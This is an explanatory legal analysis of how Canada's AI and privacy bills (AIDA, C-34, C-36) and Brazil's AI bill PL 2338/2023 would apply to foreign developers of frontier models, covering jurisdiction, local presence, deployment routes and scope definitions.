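# How Canadian and Brazilian AI laws reach foreign developers of frontier models

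## How a national law can bind an AI company based abroad

Most of the advanced AI models that people use in Canada and Brazil come from companies based in the United States, such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Both countries are working on laws that would put duties on those companies. Both face the difficulty that a state's police, courts and bailiffs work inside its borders, while the company it wants to regulate may have only customers there. This is a problem of extraterritorial jurisdiction, a state's power over people and conduct outside its territory. It arose with shipping, cartels, online gambling and social networks before AI. The present debate centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

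Suppose a fifteen-year-old in Winnipeg and another in Recife use the same chatbot, which a company in California built and runs. The teenagers downloaded an app and accepted its terms, and neither family has ever dealt with an office or a salesperson. The chatbot gives both teenagers advice that could hurt them. What can Canada and Brazil each require of the company?

### Making rules, hearing cases, enforcing results

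The word "jurisdiction" covers three different powers, and a state can hold one without the others.

Prescriptive jurisdiction is the power to make rules that cover some conduct. States usually justify it by events on their territory, the nationality of the people involved, or effects felt at home. The chatbot case is fairly easy because the harmful answer appeared on a screen in Winnipeg, so Canada can treat the conduct as partly Canadian even though the company wrote all the code in California. A legislature that wants to reach such a company specifies in its statute what makes the law apply, such as offering a service to people in the country. The EU did this in its AI Act, and international law does not prevent Canada or Brazil from doing the same.

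Adjudicative jurisdiction is the power of a court or regulator to hear a case against a particular defendant. Canadian courts ask whether the dispute has a "real and substantial connection" to the place where the court sits. Brazil's code of civil procedure lets consumers who live in Brazil sue in Brazilian courts, whoever the seller is. If a company has had proper notice but ignores the proceedings, the court can rule in its absence.

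Enforcement jurisdiction is a state's power to put a legal decision into effect by seizing money, searching an office, cutting off a service or arresting someone. A state can use this power in another country only if that country agrees.

The textbook authority is the *Lotus* case of 1927. A French steamer, the *Lotus*, had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people from the Turkish ship. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey arrested and tried the French officer who had been on watch. France objected, but the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, sided with Turkey. It held that states have wide freedom to apply their own law to events abroad, but may not exercise power on another state's territory without permission. Later treaties reversed the result for ship collisions, and lawyers still argue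 about how wide the freedom is, but they don't seriously dispute the ban on acting inside another country.

Turkey could try the officer because he had come ashore. If the ship had turned back for France, Turkish law would still have applied to him, but Turkey could have done very little to enforce it. A Californian company with no staff or money in Canada is in roughly the same position as an officer who stayed at sea.

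The Canadian bills would allow fines far larger than Canada could collect on its own from some foreign companies. According to Fasken's *Government of Canada introduces the Safe Social Media Act* (2026), an operator convicted on indictment of offences such as defying the new regulator's orders could be fined up to 5% of its gross global revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater. For a company with $10 billion in worldwide revenue, the maximum is $500 million. If that company's only Canadian asset were a Toronto bank account holding $2 million, Canada could take only that $2 million by its own means. To collect the rest, it would need the company to pay voluntarily or a foreign court to help. American courts, by a long-standing rule, do not collect other countries' fines, though they are more willing to enforce an ordinary foreign judgment for damages.

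The maximum fine is a poor guide to how much a regulator can collect. The amount depends on what assets the company has in the country and how much it wants to keep selling there. A company that expects to earn more in Brazil over the next few years than it would pay in fines has a reason to pay even if nobody could force it to.

### What the companies have on the ground

Local presence means staff, a subsidiary, a legal representative, bank accounts or other assets in the country. The large American technology groups have had a local presence in Canada and Brazil for many years, mostly because of their advertising, software and cloud computing businesses. It is less clear what presence the newer AI companies have there.

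| Company | Canada | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Subsidiary; offices including Toronto and Montreal; cloud data centres | Subsidiary; offices including São Paulo; cloud data centres |
| Microsoft | Subsidiary; offices including Toronto and Vancouver; cloud data centres | Subsidiary; offices including São Paulo; cloud data centres |
| Meta | Subsidiary; office in Toronto | Subsidiary; office in São Paulo |
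| OpenAI | Not confirmed | São Paulo office, announced in August 2025 |
| Anthropic | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| xAI | Not confirmed | Not confirmed for xAI itself; its affiliate X, the social network, has had a Brazilian subsidiary |

A company marked "Not confirmed" may still have a local office. These companies open offices quickly, and the entries are general background rather than the results of a registry search in December 2026. A regulator would check the company register just before serving papers.

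A local subsidiary gives a regulator less power over a foreign developer than it may appear to. Google's Canadian company is a separate legal person from the American one that trains the Gemini models, so an order against the Canadian company does not automatically bind the American one. Still, the subsidiary has a street address, employees and a bank account, which give a regulator much more leverage than it has over a company whose only local presence is an app.

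### Four ways a model reaches a user

So far the teenagers have used the maker's own app. A model can also reach somebody in Winnipeg or Recife by other routes, and the legal position changes with the route. Two roles help distinguish the routes. A provider is a company that develops a model and offers it under its own name. A deployer is a business or public body that uses someone else's model in its own product or work.

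When a provider offers its own app, there is no deployer. The user contracts with the provider and sends it their conversations, and the provider can usually infer the user's country from the payment card or network address. If a statute covers chatbots, the provider is the obvious company to hold responsible.

An API lets other firms pay to have their software send requests to a model. If a clinic in Recife buys access and builds an assistant that answers patients' questions, the clinic is the deployer. The patients deal with the clinic and may never learn whose model produced the answers. Brazil can easily enforce its law against the clinic, which has a building and a tax number there. Whether it can also reach the provider depends on whether selling access to a Brazilian business counts as supplying the Brazilian market. The provider keeps an important power over the clinic because it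 can shut off the clinic's account at any time.

A model can also reach users inside another company's product, as OpenAI's models do in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. A software company in Munich might build a Californian provider's frontier model into its bookkeeping program and sell the program to a shop in Winnipeg. The provider may not know that it has any users in Canada. A law that applies to companies offering a service to people in Canada easily covers the Munich company, the deployer. It covers the provider only if the drafters accounted for companies further up the supply chain.

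Some providers release open weights, which are model files that anyone can download and run without the provider's further involvement. Meta released its Llama models this way. Once a student in Recife has the files on a university server, the provider cannot see what the student does with them or shut the model off. Brazil could order the provider to stop distributing new copies, but existing ones would keep working. A duty to test the model before release could still help, because the provider controls the model until then.

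A claim that a law "covers ChatGPT" or "covers Llama" is therefore incomplete without an explanation of how the law reaches the provider. A statute can clearly cover a provider for its own app but not for the same model in a bookkeeping program.

### Where the legislation stands in December 2026

Neither Canada nor Brazil has a general AI statute in force. Brazil has a bill for one, while Canada's bill did not pass and its government is now trying narrower laws.

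Brazil's Senate passed the country's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, on 10 December 2024, after nearly 200 amendments (Brasil de Fato, *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial*, 2024). The bill sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to people's lives and fundamental rights and sets different rules for each level. It would also make AI developers pay rights holders (Caldero, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, 2026), which would affect foreign companies that train on Brazilian news. The bill went to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023).

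Brazil's AI bill slowed down in the Chamber of Deputies. A special committee held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025 (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025). On 9 June 2026, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. According to Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026), he said that Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy in charge of the text, had not finished the report and that the Chamber needed to talk to the Senate first. The second reason is partly procedural. Under the constitution, a bill that the second house amends goes back to the first, so a Chamber version without the Senate's agreement could face another long delay. By mid-July, the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

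The elections have passed, and the Chamber has little time left to vote on the AI bill this year. On 2 December Motta announced three weeks of intensive voting before the recess, which is due to start on 23 December. *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano* (Grandi, 2026) lists the 2027 budget as the main priority. The same day the Chamber put 16 bills on a fast track, including one on taxing data-centre services and one on police access to platform users' data. *Câmara adia novamente votação do projeto de lei de mercados digitais* (Altoé, 2026) reports that the Chamber also still has to vote on a separate digital markets bill, which it postponed again on 24 November. If the AI bill isn't voted on before the recess, it passes to the deputies who take office on 1 February 2027. It should survive the changeover, because the Chamber's rules exempt bills that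 came from the Senate from the usual shelving at the end of a legislature.

In the meantime, Brazil's existing data protection, consumer and internet laws already apply to a lot of what a chatbot does. Startupi describes companies as facing a regulatory vacuum, which seems too strong. The same article also points to strict demands from Brazil's electoral court for the 2026 campaign.

Canada's failed AI bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), was Part 3 of Bill C-27, which the government introduced on 16 June 2022. AIDA would have required risk assessments, record-keeping and published descriptions for "high-impact" AI systems. Bill C-27 died on 6 January 2025, according to Gowling WLG's timeline of the privacy reforms, because prorogation ended the parliamentary session before the bill had passed. The government has not revived AIDA. DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* (2026)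 calls this a deliberate shift to several smaller bills, after industry criticised AIDA as potentially stricter than the EU's law. The government introduced two of these bills in June 2026, alongside a new national AI strategy, in the last two weeks of the parliamentary sitting, according to Karadeglija's *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (2026).

Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would matter most to the teenager in Winnipeg. The government introduced it on 10 June, according to Parliament of Canada's *C-34, 45th Parliament, 1st session* (2026). It would place a duty of care on operators of major AI chatbots as well as large social media platforms, and require them to draw up a digital safety plan for a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. As of 5 December, the bill was before the House of Commons heritage committee with one day of public testimony left.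 In *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), MediaPolicy.ca expects the committee to turn to amendments in the new year. The governing Liberals have a majority, so the minister, Marc Miller, will largely decide which amendments succeed.

The regulator would need time to start work after the bill passes. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, quotes the Conservative MP Jacob Mantle, who told the House that by the government's own estimates the body would need 12 to 18 months or more before it could issue orders or guidance. If the bill became law in spring 2027, the first order against a foreign chatbot company might come in 2028. Geist also complains that the bill leaves dozens of key issues to later regulations, and Fasken notes that the specific services it will cover are still undecided.

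Bill C-36 followed on 15 June. Hicks Morley's *Canada Tables Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026) explains that it would replace the main part of Canada's 25-year-old private-sector privacy law (PIPEDA) and apply to organisations that collect, use or disclose personal information in the course of commercial activities. A chatbot company does this when it stores what users tell it. DLA Piper puts the administrative monetary penalties, which a regulator imposes without a criminal trial, at up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater. The regulator would be the commission that C-34 creates, renamed and given a wider mandate.

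C-36 therefore cannot take effect until C-34 is in force. According to Parliament of Canada's *C-36, 45th Parliament, 1st session* (2026), C-36 sat at second reading over the summer without debate. On 19 September, Rijo (2026) reported in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* that the bill's fate still depended on the fall session. PIPEDA remains in force until it is replaced, so a foreign AI company with Canadian users already has a federal privacy law to consider.

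## Which foreign AI services the Canadian bills would cover

Since 2022, three Canadian bills have set different tests for whether they apply to AI companies abroad. AIDA, the AI bill that died in January 2025, would have applied to trade in AI systems. Bill C-34 would apply to chatbots that the public in Canada can access, and Bill C-36 would apply to the commercial handling of personal information. The same model could therefore bring a Californian company under one bill but not another.

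### AIDA and trade across borders

The original AIDA bill, introduced in 2022, put duties on the person "responsible" for an AI system. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) reproduces the bill's definition, which included anyone who designed, developed, supplied or ran the system "in the course of international or interprovincial trade and commerce". The definition applied regardless of where the person lived or where the company kept its servers. The bill would have covered a California company that sold subscriptions in Winnipeg, because the company was trading internationally.

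The definition included design and development, so a company training a model in California for later sale abroad might have had Canadian duties before any Canadian had seen the product.

The government proposed to change this in November 2023. Amendments that Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) sent to the House of Commons industry committee would replace the old definitions with a new section 5.1. AIDA would apply to any AI system or machine learning model "made available in the course of international or interprovincial trade and commerce", and to the running of systems used in that trade. The department's explanatory notes describe this as the point at which a system is "placed on the market" or put into use, and give alignment with the EU AI Act as a reason. "Placed on the market" is the EU's phrase, and the section itself uses only "made available".

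The same amendments introduced the category that would have mattered most for frontier models. A "general-purpose system" was one designed, or designed to be adapted, for use in many fields and for many purposes. Before anyone made such a system available in international or interprovincial trade "for the first time", that person would have had to:

- assess the harm that reasonably foreseeable uses could do, take measures against it and test whether the measures worked;
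- make best efforts to let the public recognise the system's output as AI-generated;
- have a qualified third party assess whether it had met the requirements.

A change that altered the system's risks would have legally made it a new system, so a provider might have had to repeat all of this for a major update.

Under these rules, a company releasing a new general-purpose chatbot to Canadians would have had duties even if it had no office, employees or bank account in Canada. If someone in Winnipeg downloaded the app, the company would have been supplying it across a border, which counted as international trade. The duties would have fallen on the company because it was making the system available for the first time, and it would have had to meet them before the release.

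The amendments also had a fallback for foreign companies that ignored the law. Anyone managing the operations of a general-purpose system would have had to make sure the requirements were met if they had reason to believe that nobody had met them. Similarly, a company that supplied a "high-impact" system, such as one for hiring, health care or policing, would have had to make sure that the model inside it met AIDA's standards, even if the model's developer had no duties of its own. A Canadian deployer that couldn't get the right paperwork from its foreign supplier would have had to find another supplier.

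The amendments covered open-weight models less clearly. They distinguished models from systems, and the duties for models applied only when somebody supplied one "for incorporation into a high-impact system". A company that posted weights for anyone to use could have argued that it had released a model rather than a system, and that it had no high-impact use in mind.

Section 5.1 also did not mention Canada. Read literally, it covered international trade between other countries, such as a sale from France to Japan. A Canadian court would presumably have narrowed it by requiring a real and substantial connection to Canada.

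The wording about trade also had a domestic purpose. It tied the duties to cross-border trade, which reduced the risk of a constitutional challenge. The constitution gives the federal Parliament power over trade and commerce, and gives the provinces power over "property and civil rights", which includes most contracts and local business. Since the 1880s the courts have read the federal power as mainly covering trade that crosses a provincial or national border, along with some regulation of the economy as a whole. A federal law that covered every AI system, including one that a Halifax company sold only in Nova Scotia, would have invited a challenge.

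This limit would not have exempted foreign developers, because everything they sell in Canada crosses a border. AIDA would therefore have applied more certainly to a company in California than to one in Halifax.

### How Bill C-34 defines a chatbot

Bill C-34 drops the attempt to regulate AI systems in general. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) defines a "chatbot service" as an AI system with five features:

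- (a) it communicates over the Internet;
- (b) people can get it on a website or app that is "publicly accessible in Canada";
- (c) it converses in natural language, with replies that adapt to the user and seem human;
- (d) it is "capable of being used" to simulate a lasting human-like relationship, such as a friendship, a romance or therapy;
- (e) neither its developer nor the person operating it has fully determined its replies in advance.

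Condition (b) sets the territorial requirement, which is easy to meet. A company doesn't need to sell anything in Canada, advertise there or show prices in Canadian dollars. A chatbot with a Korean-only interface meets the condition if the page loads in Toronto, even if its owner has never considered Canada.

The bill does not define "publicly accessible", but the term presumably excludes an assistant that a bank provides only to its own staff. A chatbot behind a paywall probably still counts, since anyone willing to pay can use it. A provider could take its chatbot outside the definition by blocking visitors from Canada. Some people would get around the block with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, so the provider would still have to work out how thorough the blocking must be.

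Feature (d) depends on what a chatbot can do, not what its maker markets it for, so it can cover general assistants such as ChatGPT. OpenAI doesn't market ChatGPT mainly as a friend or therapist, but people can use it as one over many sessions, which is all the definition requires. The technology lawyer Barry Sookman points out that some American state laws cover only companion chatbots, while C-34 is broader.

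A simple customer-service bot that picks from a fixed list of replies would not meet (e). The federal cabinet could also exempt AI systems that "exclusively" serve a purpose named in regulations. It might exempt a bot that only tracks parcels, for example, but the exemption couldn't cover a general assistant, which has no single purpose.

### Which chatbots the bill would regulate

Most of the bill's duties apply only to a "regulated chatbot service". Under section 7, a chatbot is regulated if it has at least the "significant number of users" set by regulation. A smaller one is regulated if the cabinet designates it because it poses "a significant risk of harm to individuals in Canada".

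The bill doesn't set a number for the user threshold or specify that the users must be in Canada. The cabinet would decide how to count users and could set different thresholds for different types of chatbot. If it chose one million, a companion app with three million users in Asia and 2,000 in Canada would exceed the threshold on a worldwide count but fall far below it on a Canadian one. A Canadian count seems more natural, since the bill's stated purposes are mostly about people in Canada, but section 7 doesn't require it.

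The cabinet could use designation to regulate a small foreign service that looked dangerous. But designation also depends on the user threshold, because the bill allows it only for a chatbot with fewer users than the regulations require. On this wording, no chatbot would be regulated until the cabinet had set that number, even if the rest of the law were already in force.

The new Digital Safety Commission would also have to find out how many users a foreign chatbot has. Under section 9, it could demand this information from anyone who operates a chatbot service, whether or not the service is regulated, and a company that refused could face a penalty. A small company in Singapore might therefore have to report its user numbers even if it turned out to have no further duties. Companies count users in different ways (monthly users, registered accounts, people who never log in), so the Commission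 would need to specify which count it wants.

The duties for a regulated chatbot fall on its "operator", meaning a person who "through any means, operates a regulated service". "Person" includes corporations, partnerships and trusts, and the definition has no condition about residence, incorporation or assets, so an American corporation can be an operator on the same terms as a Toronto start-up. The words "through any means" seem intended to stop a company from avoiding the duties by running its chatbot through a subsidiary or contractor. The bill doesn't explain what "operates" means, which matters when a second company is involved.

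### What an operator would have to do

Sections 48 to 58 set out the duties specific to chatbots. The operator must take adequate measures against the risk that the chatbot will communicate harmful content. The bill lists seven types of such content, including child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, content that pushes a child towards self-harm, and terrorist content. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously hurt someone, the chatbot must break off the conversation at once and direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a human. The operator must also reduce the risk that the chatbot will pose as a human or a licensed professional, encourage violence or self-harm, or use manipulative techniques to build an emotional attachment that could cut the user off from other people. It must publish user guidelines and give users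 a way to flag problems and a contact person. It must also send the Commission a digital safety plan and publish most of it. The plan must cover the operator's risk assessment, its safety measures and how well they work, the findings of its own research on harms, and any criteria it has for alerting the police to a user who may kill or seriously injure someone. Such alerts became a national issue after the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Sections 20 to 25 add duties that also apply to social media companies, such as building in child-protection features.

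### Apps, APIs, other firms' products and open weights

The ChatGPT app is the service the bills would most clearly cover. It runs over the Internet, is available to anyone in Canada, holds conversations, and can act as a user's friend for months. OpenAI developed and operates it. Only the threshold remains unsettled, and a cabinet seems very unlikely to set one that excludes the world's best-known chatbot. The same reasoning applies to the Claude and Gemini apps, depending on how many users each has.

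A chatbot inside a social network is slightly harder to classify. Meta has put its assistant into WhatsApp, and C-34 exempts private messaging features from the duties of social media operators. Meta probably couldn't rely on that exemption for its assistant, because the exemption doesn't mention chatbot operators and defines private messaging as communication between users, which the assistant is not.

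A bare API probably falls outside the definition. It serves other companies' software and usually comes with no public website or app where someone in Canada can hold a conversation, so it fails (b) and arguably (c). But providers often offer a web page where developers can try a model by chatting with it, and that page might well qualify on its own.

If a Winnipeg company uses the API to build a public mental-health chatbot, the chatbot meets the definition. The company seems to be the operator because it chooses the purpose, writes the instructions and runs the app. It is also the one that can publish guidelines in the app and appoint a contact person.

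The better reading is that only the Winnipeg company operates the chatbot, unless the Californian provider takes part in running the app. Feature (e) distinguishes "the developer of the system" from "the person that operates the system", so the drafters evidently saw that these could be different companies. The duties also presuppose somebody who deals with the users. Someone could still argue that the provider is an operator too, since its servers compute every answer and the definition doesn't limit a service to one operator.

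The Winnipeg company would then have duties that it can only partly fulfil alone. It can add its own filter to detect a suicidal user and show a crisis line, but it cannot retrain the model to be less manipulative and may not know how the provider tested it. It would want the provider to promise certain safeguards in the contract and to share test results for the digital safety plan. A large provider could refuse, and C-34 gives the small customer no way to require these terms. AIDA's fallback would have put more pressure on the supplier, because the deployer would have been responsible for any testing and records that the supplier had skipped.

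Section 7 leaves another gap because it counts users for each chatbot service, not for each model. If the threshold were one million users and 40 Canadian companies each ran a chatbot with 100,000 users on the same foreign model, four million people would be using that model, but none of the chatbots would reach the threshold. The cabinet could designate the chatbots one at a time if it found a significant risk in each.

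Much the same analysis applies when a foreign company builds another company's model into a finished product. Microsoft, not OpenAI, would most naturally be the operator of the Copilot assistant. A Munich company that offers a bookkeeping program with a built-in assistant could also be an operator if the public in Canada can get the program and the assistant can do more than bookkeeping. If the assistant answers only questions about invoices, it probably does not meet (d).

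Downloadable weights are not a chatbot service, because they can't converse with anyone until somebody runs them. C-34 also doesn't apply to a student in Winnipeg who runs an open model on a laptop, because the student isn't offering it to the public. If a Canadian company puts the same model on a public website as a chatbot, that company becomes the operator, and the foreign developer who released the weights has no duty under the bill. But when Meta runs a chatbot on its own site, it is in the same position as OpenAI with ChatGPT.

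### What Bill C-34 leaves out

Nearly all of C-34's chatbot rules concern what happens once the public is using a chatbot. The bill has no rules on how a company trains a model, no test that a model must pass before release, and no requirement to protect weights from theft or plan for losing control of an AI system. A foreign company could train one of the most capable models in the world, use it internally and sell it to businesses through an API without becoming an operator.

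The bill touches on catastrophic misuse only in its definition of terrorist content, which includes offering someone "training, skills or expertise" for carrying out an attack. A chatbot that taught an extremist to make a biological weapon would produce such content. The operator has to reduce the risk of such an answer, but it does not have to find out before release whether its model contains the necessary knowledge. The bill's definition of terrorism also requires a political, religious or ideological purpose, so content that helped a poisoner with a private grudge would have to fall under another rule, such as the one against encouraging violence.

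The Commission could widen the rules somewhat by adding new types of "harmful behaviour" through regulation. For instance, it might try to add breaking into computer systems. This power probably would not extend to a full set of rules for frontier models, because the behaviour has to be something the chatbot service does.

C-34 has no frontier-model transparency rules like those of California and New York. One sentence in Sookman's commentary reads as if it did, but the sentence is probably missing a "not". Elsewhere, Sookman approves of the bill's narrower approach and credits the government with avoiding what he considers the flaws of AIDA and the EU AI Act.

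The omission seems deliberate. Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026) notes that the June 2026 national AI strategy called for modernising privacy law but kept a "conspicuous silence on AI legislation". The paper describes the government's AI rules as split between C-34's chatbot provisions and C-36's provisions on privacy and automated decisions.

### Personal information under Bill C-36

Bill C-36 would apply much more broadly than C-34 and has no minimum number of users. Section 6 of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026) would apply the bill to "every organization" that collects, uses or discloses personal information in the course of commercial activities. The bill defines personal information as information about an identifiable individual, including anything "inferred about the individual". If the teenager in Winnipeg tells a chatbot about trouble sleeping and the company's software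 infers that the teenager is depressed, both the statement and the inference would be personal information. Because the user is under 18, the bill would also treat both as "sensitive".

Under section 6, the law also covers personal information that an organization collects, uses or discloses "interprovincially or internationally". The section does not specify what connection to Canada a data flow or a foreign company must have to be covered. By contrast, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, specifies that it covers companies outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour.

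PIPEDA, the law that C-36 would replace, has no such rule either. Canadian courts have still applied it to foreign companies whose activities have a real and substantial connection to Canada, and they would probably do the same with C-36. The bill's statement of purpose would support this, since it refers to "an era in which data is constantly flowing across borders".

privacylawyer.ca's *Canada's proposed new privacy law* (2026) expects lawyers and regulators to argue for some time about how far the "internationally" clause reaches. Its examples are domestic, such as a Nova Scotia non-profit that stores data in Ontario. The clause doesn't mention commercial activity, so it might bring in organizations that PIPEDA leaves alone. The post guesses that the drafters had a different aim, which was to show the EU that Canadian law protects data arriving from Europe. The clause also begins with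 "for greater certainty", words that drafters normally use to clarify a rule and not to create one. That makes it a weak basis for a large new claim over foreign companies.

None of this is likely to matter for a provider with its own app in Canada. OpenAI collects conversations from people in Canada as part of its business there, and a court seems very unlikely to find too little connection. Provincial privacy laws don't change the result. C-36 lets the cabinet exempt organizations for what they do within a province, but conversations sent from Winnipeg to California leave the province.

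C-36 also addresses API access more fully than C-34 does. An organization that decides to collect information and determines its purposes is accountable for that information, even if another company, called a "service provider", processes it. If a Winnipeg clinic sent patients' messages to a Californian company's model, the clinic would be accountable and would have to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that the company gave the messages equivalent protection. The company would have only the duties on security and data breaches. But if it used the messages for its own purposes, such as training its next model, all of the bill's obligations for organizations would apply to it.

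C-36 would also require the clinic, like any organization, to complete a privacy impact assessment before disclosing or transferring personal information outside Canada. Fasken explains that the clinic would then have to reduce the risks it found, for example through contract terms or a certification scheme. PIPEDA has no comparable requirement, according to privacylawyer.ca. A foreign provider that wants Canadian business customers would have a commercial reason to prepare the documents they need, even if no regulator contacted it.

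The bill is hardest to apply to training. If OpenAI wanted to train a new model on conversations it already has, it could ask for consent, but it would have to explain the purpose and foreseeable consequences in plain language. It also couldn't make consent a condition of using the chatbot unless training was necessary to provide the service, which would be hard to show. Section 21 would let it use the conversations without consent for "internal research, analysis and development" if it first removed what directly identifies people. That is difficult with chat logs, where people mention names, schools and employers in passing. It is also debatable whether training a model sold to the public counts as internal use.

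Section 21 lets a company use information but not collect it, so it doesn't cover taking text from the public web. Section 50 permits collecting publicly available information, but only the kinds that regulations specify, so a company can't collect a Canadian's blog merely because anyone can read it. The most promising exception for an AI company is "legitimate interest" in section 18, which does allow collection. The company must first complete a privacy impact assessment, and it must show that its interest outweighs any foreseeable harm to the individual and that a reasonable person would expect the activity. The exception doesn't apply if the purpose is to influence the individual's behaviour or decisions.

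Fasken presents the bill's broader exceptions as a response to the limits of consent, citing training on publicly accessible information as an example. Commentary on privacylawyer.ca expresses surprise that nothing in the bill expressly permits collecting public personal information for training, given how keen the government is on AI. Both readings can be right, because the bill contains no permission written for AI training, but a company could try to justify training as a legitimate interest. The outcome would then depend on whether a reasonable person who posted on a forum in 2015 would expect an AI company to collect the post. A regulation under section 50 could settle much of this either way.

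The missing territorial rule matters most for a developer with no Canadian users. For example, a company in Texas might train an open model on web pages stored in Virginia, some of which contain information about people in Canada, then post the weights and sell nothing in Canada. C-34 wouldn't apply to this company, but C-36 might, because the people concerned live in Canada and anyone there can download the model. However, the information may never have crossed the Canadian border on its way to the company, which wouldn't know whether C-36 applied until a court ruled.

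### How much the regulations would decide

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, complains that C-34 leaves dozens of important issues to regulations. Sookman agrees, writing that almost all of the details remain uncertain and that AIDA had the same problem. He writes that some people will call this a flexible way to deal with fast-moving technology, while others will object that Parliament is handing its power to unaccountable officials.

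The government made its fullest case for flexibility in 2023, when it was defending AIDA, not C-34. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada proposed putting the list of high-impact uses in a schedule that the cabinet could change as the technology developed, and pointed out that Canada's laws on dangerous goods and hazardous products already worked this way. AIDA's history supports the argument, because a regulation would have been quicker to change than the bill. ChatGPT came out five months after the bill was introduced, and by late 2023 the government was asking a committee to add a new category for general-purpose systems.

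This is a good reason to leave technical matters, such as what a chatbot should show a user in crisis, to regulations, but a weaker reason to leave the user threshold out of the law. Canada's Parliament could follow the EU's Digital Services Act, which Sookman names as one of C-34's models. That act sets its threshold for the largest platforms in the law itself, at 45 million monthly users in the EU, and provides a way to adjust it.

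C-34 also has fewer safeguards for the threshold than for some less important decisions. Before the cabinet can add a new category of online service, the Commission must analyse the risk to children and recommend the change. The Commission must also publish a draft of its own detailed rules and let operators comment. The bill requires neither an analysis nor a draft for the chatbot threshold. Federal departments usually publish draft regulations for comment as a matter of policy, but a policy is easier to set aside than a statute. Section 7 of C-34 requires only that the number be "significant", whereas the 2023 amendments to AIDA listed factors that the cabinet had to consider before changing the high-impact uses, including the severity of possible harm and whether another law already dealt with it.

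For OpenAI, the main uncertainty is when the duties will start and what exactly they will require. A foreign companion-chatbot company with 50,000 Canadian users cannot tell from the bill whether it would have to comply at all. The cabinet could also change the user threshold later without going back to Parliament, so a company near the threshold would have reason to keep lobbying after the bill passed.

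## Which foreign AI services Brazilian law and the AI bill would cover

Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, would apply to almost every kind of AI system, from a bank's credit-scoring software to a frontier model, so its scope is closer to that of Canada's abandoned AIDA than to that of Bill C-34. But the bill is vague about which foreign companies it would bind. Several Brazilian laws already in force are much clearer, and a Californian company with users in Recife has to follow them.

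The version of the bill that the Senate passed in December 2024 is still the only one either house has adopted. In late August, PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) still named Aguinaldo Ribeiro as the Chamber's rapporteur (the deputy in charge of the text). He could rewrite any part of the bill.

### Developers, distributors and deployers

The definitions that determine who has duties are in the *Complementação de Voto* that Senator Eduardo Gomes, the Senate's rapporteur, submitted on 3 December 2024. Senado Federal records two later changes, neither of which concerned the definitions. The committee accepted one more amendment, which leaves rules on the circulation of online content to separate legislation, and the full Senate reworded Article 44.

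The bill gives duties to three kinds of "AI agent":

- A developer (*desenvolvedor*) develops an AI system, or commissions one, in order to place it on the market or use it in a service of its own, under its own name or brand.
- A distributor (*distribuidor*) makes a system available for someone else to deploy.
- A deployer (*aplicador*) employs or uses a system in its own name or for its own benefit, which includes configuring it, maintaining it or supplying data to run it.

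OpenAI is the developer of ChatGPT, but a Recife start-up that builds a tutoring app on OpenAI's model and sells it under its own brand could be a developer too.

Under the bill, a company can be a developer or a distributor whether or not it charges. Placing a system on the market means first making it available to users, paid or free, so both the free and subscription versions of ChatGPT count. The paid-or-free wording goes back to the original bill of May 2023, which had only two roles, "provider" and "operator". In the English translation in AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), a provider offers its system "for a fee or free of charge".

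### A bill without a territorial clause

Article 1 of the AI bill sets rules for the governance of AI systems "in Brazil" and then lists exemptions. It has no territorial clause and doesn't mention companies based abroad. The definitions in Article 4 don't mention them either, and they refer to "the market" without specifying the Brazilian one. How far the bill applies to foreign companies therefore depends on those definitions and the words "in Brazil".

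That is probably enough to cover an ordinary chatbot. When OpenAI lets people in Recife open accounts, it makes a system available to users in Brazil under its own name, and it would have trouble arguing that it had not done so on the Brazilian market.

The missing clause matters more for services not aimed at Brazil. PL 2338 has neither C-34's test of public access nor the GDPR's test of offering goods or services to people in the territory. A Brazilian court would have to decide, for example, whether a companion app available only in Korean, with 300 users in São Paulo, is on the Brazilian market.

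A foreign AI system can also affect people in Brazil when only its output reaches the country. Suppose a hospital in São Paulo emails scans to a laboratory in Lisbon, which runs an American model on them and emails back a diagnosis. Nobody has made the model available in Brazil, but the diagnosis affects a patient there. The EU AI Act covers foreign companies in this position when someone uses their system's output in the EU. Without such a rule, the laboratory and the American provider could plausibly claim that PL 2338 doesn't apply to them. The hospital would have a weaker case because it arguably uses the system for its own benefit, even though it doesn't run the software itself.

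The bill does not apply to an AI system that an individual uses for purely private, non-economic purposes. Read literally, this exempts the system as well as the person using it, so a provider could argue that the law does not cover ChatGPT when the teenager in Recife chats with it at home. A court would probably reject this argument, because Article 5 gives everyone affected by an AI system the right to know that they are dealing with one, and that right would be worth little if it did not apply at home. In his earlier *Complementação de Voto*, dated 28 November 2024, Senator Gomes described the exemption as covering private use, including private use of general-purpose systems, so its aim seems to have been to protect users.

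Article 1 also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real conditions. A Californian company could therefore train a frontier model and test it in its own laboratory without duties under the bill. The exemption would not affect other Brazilian laws.

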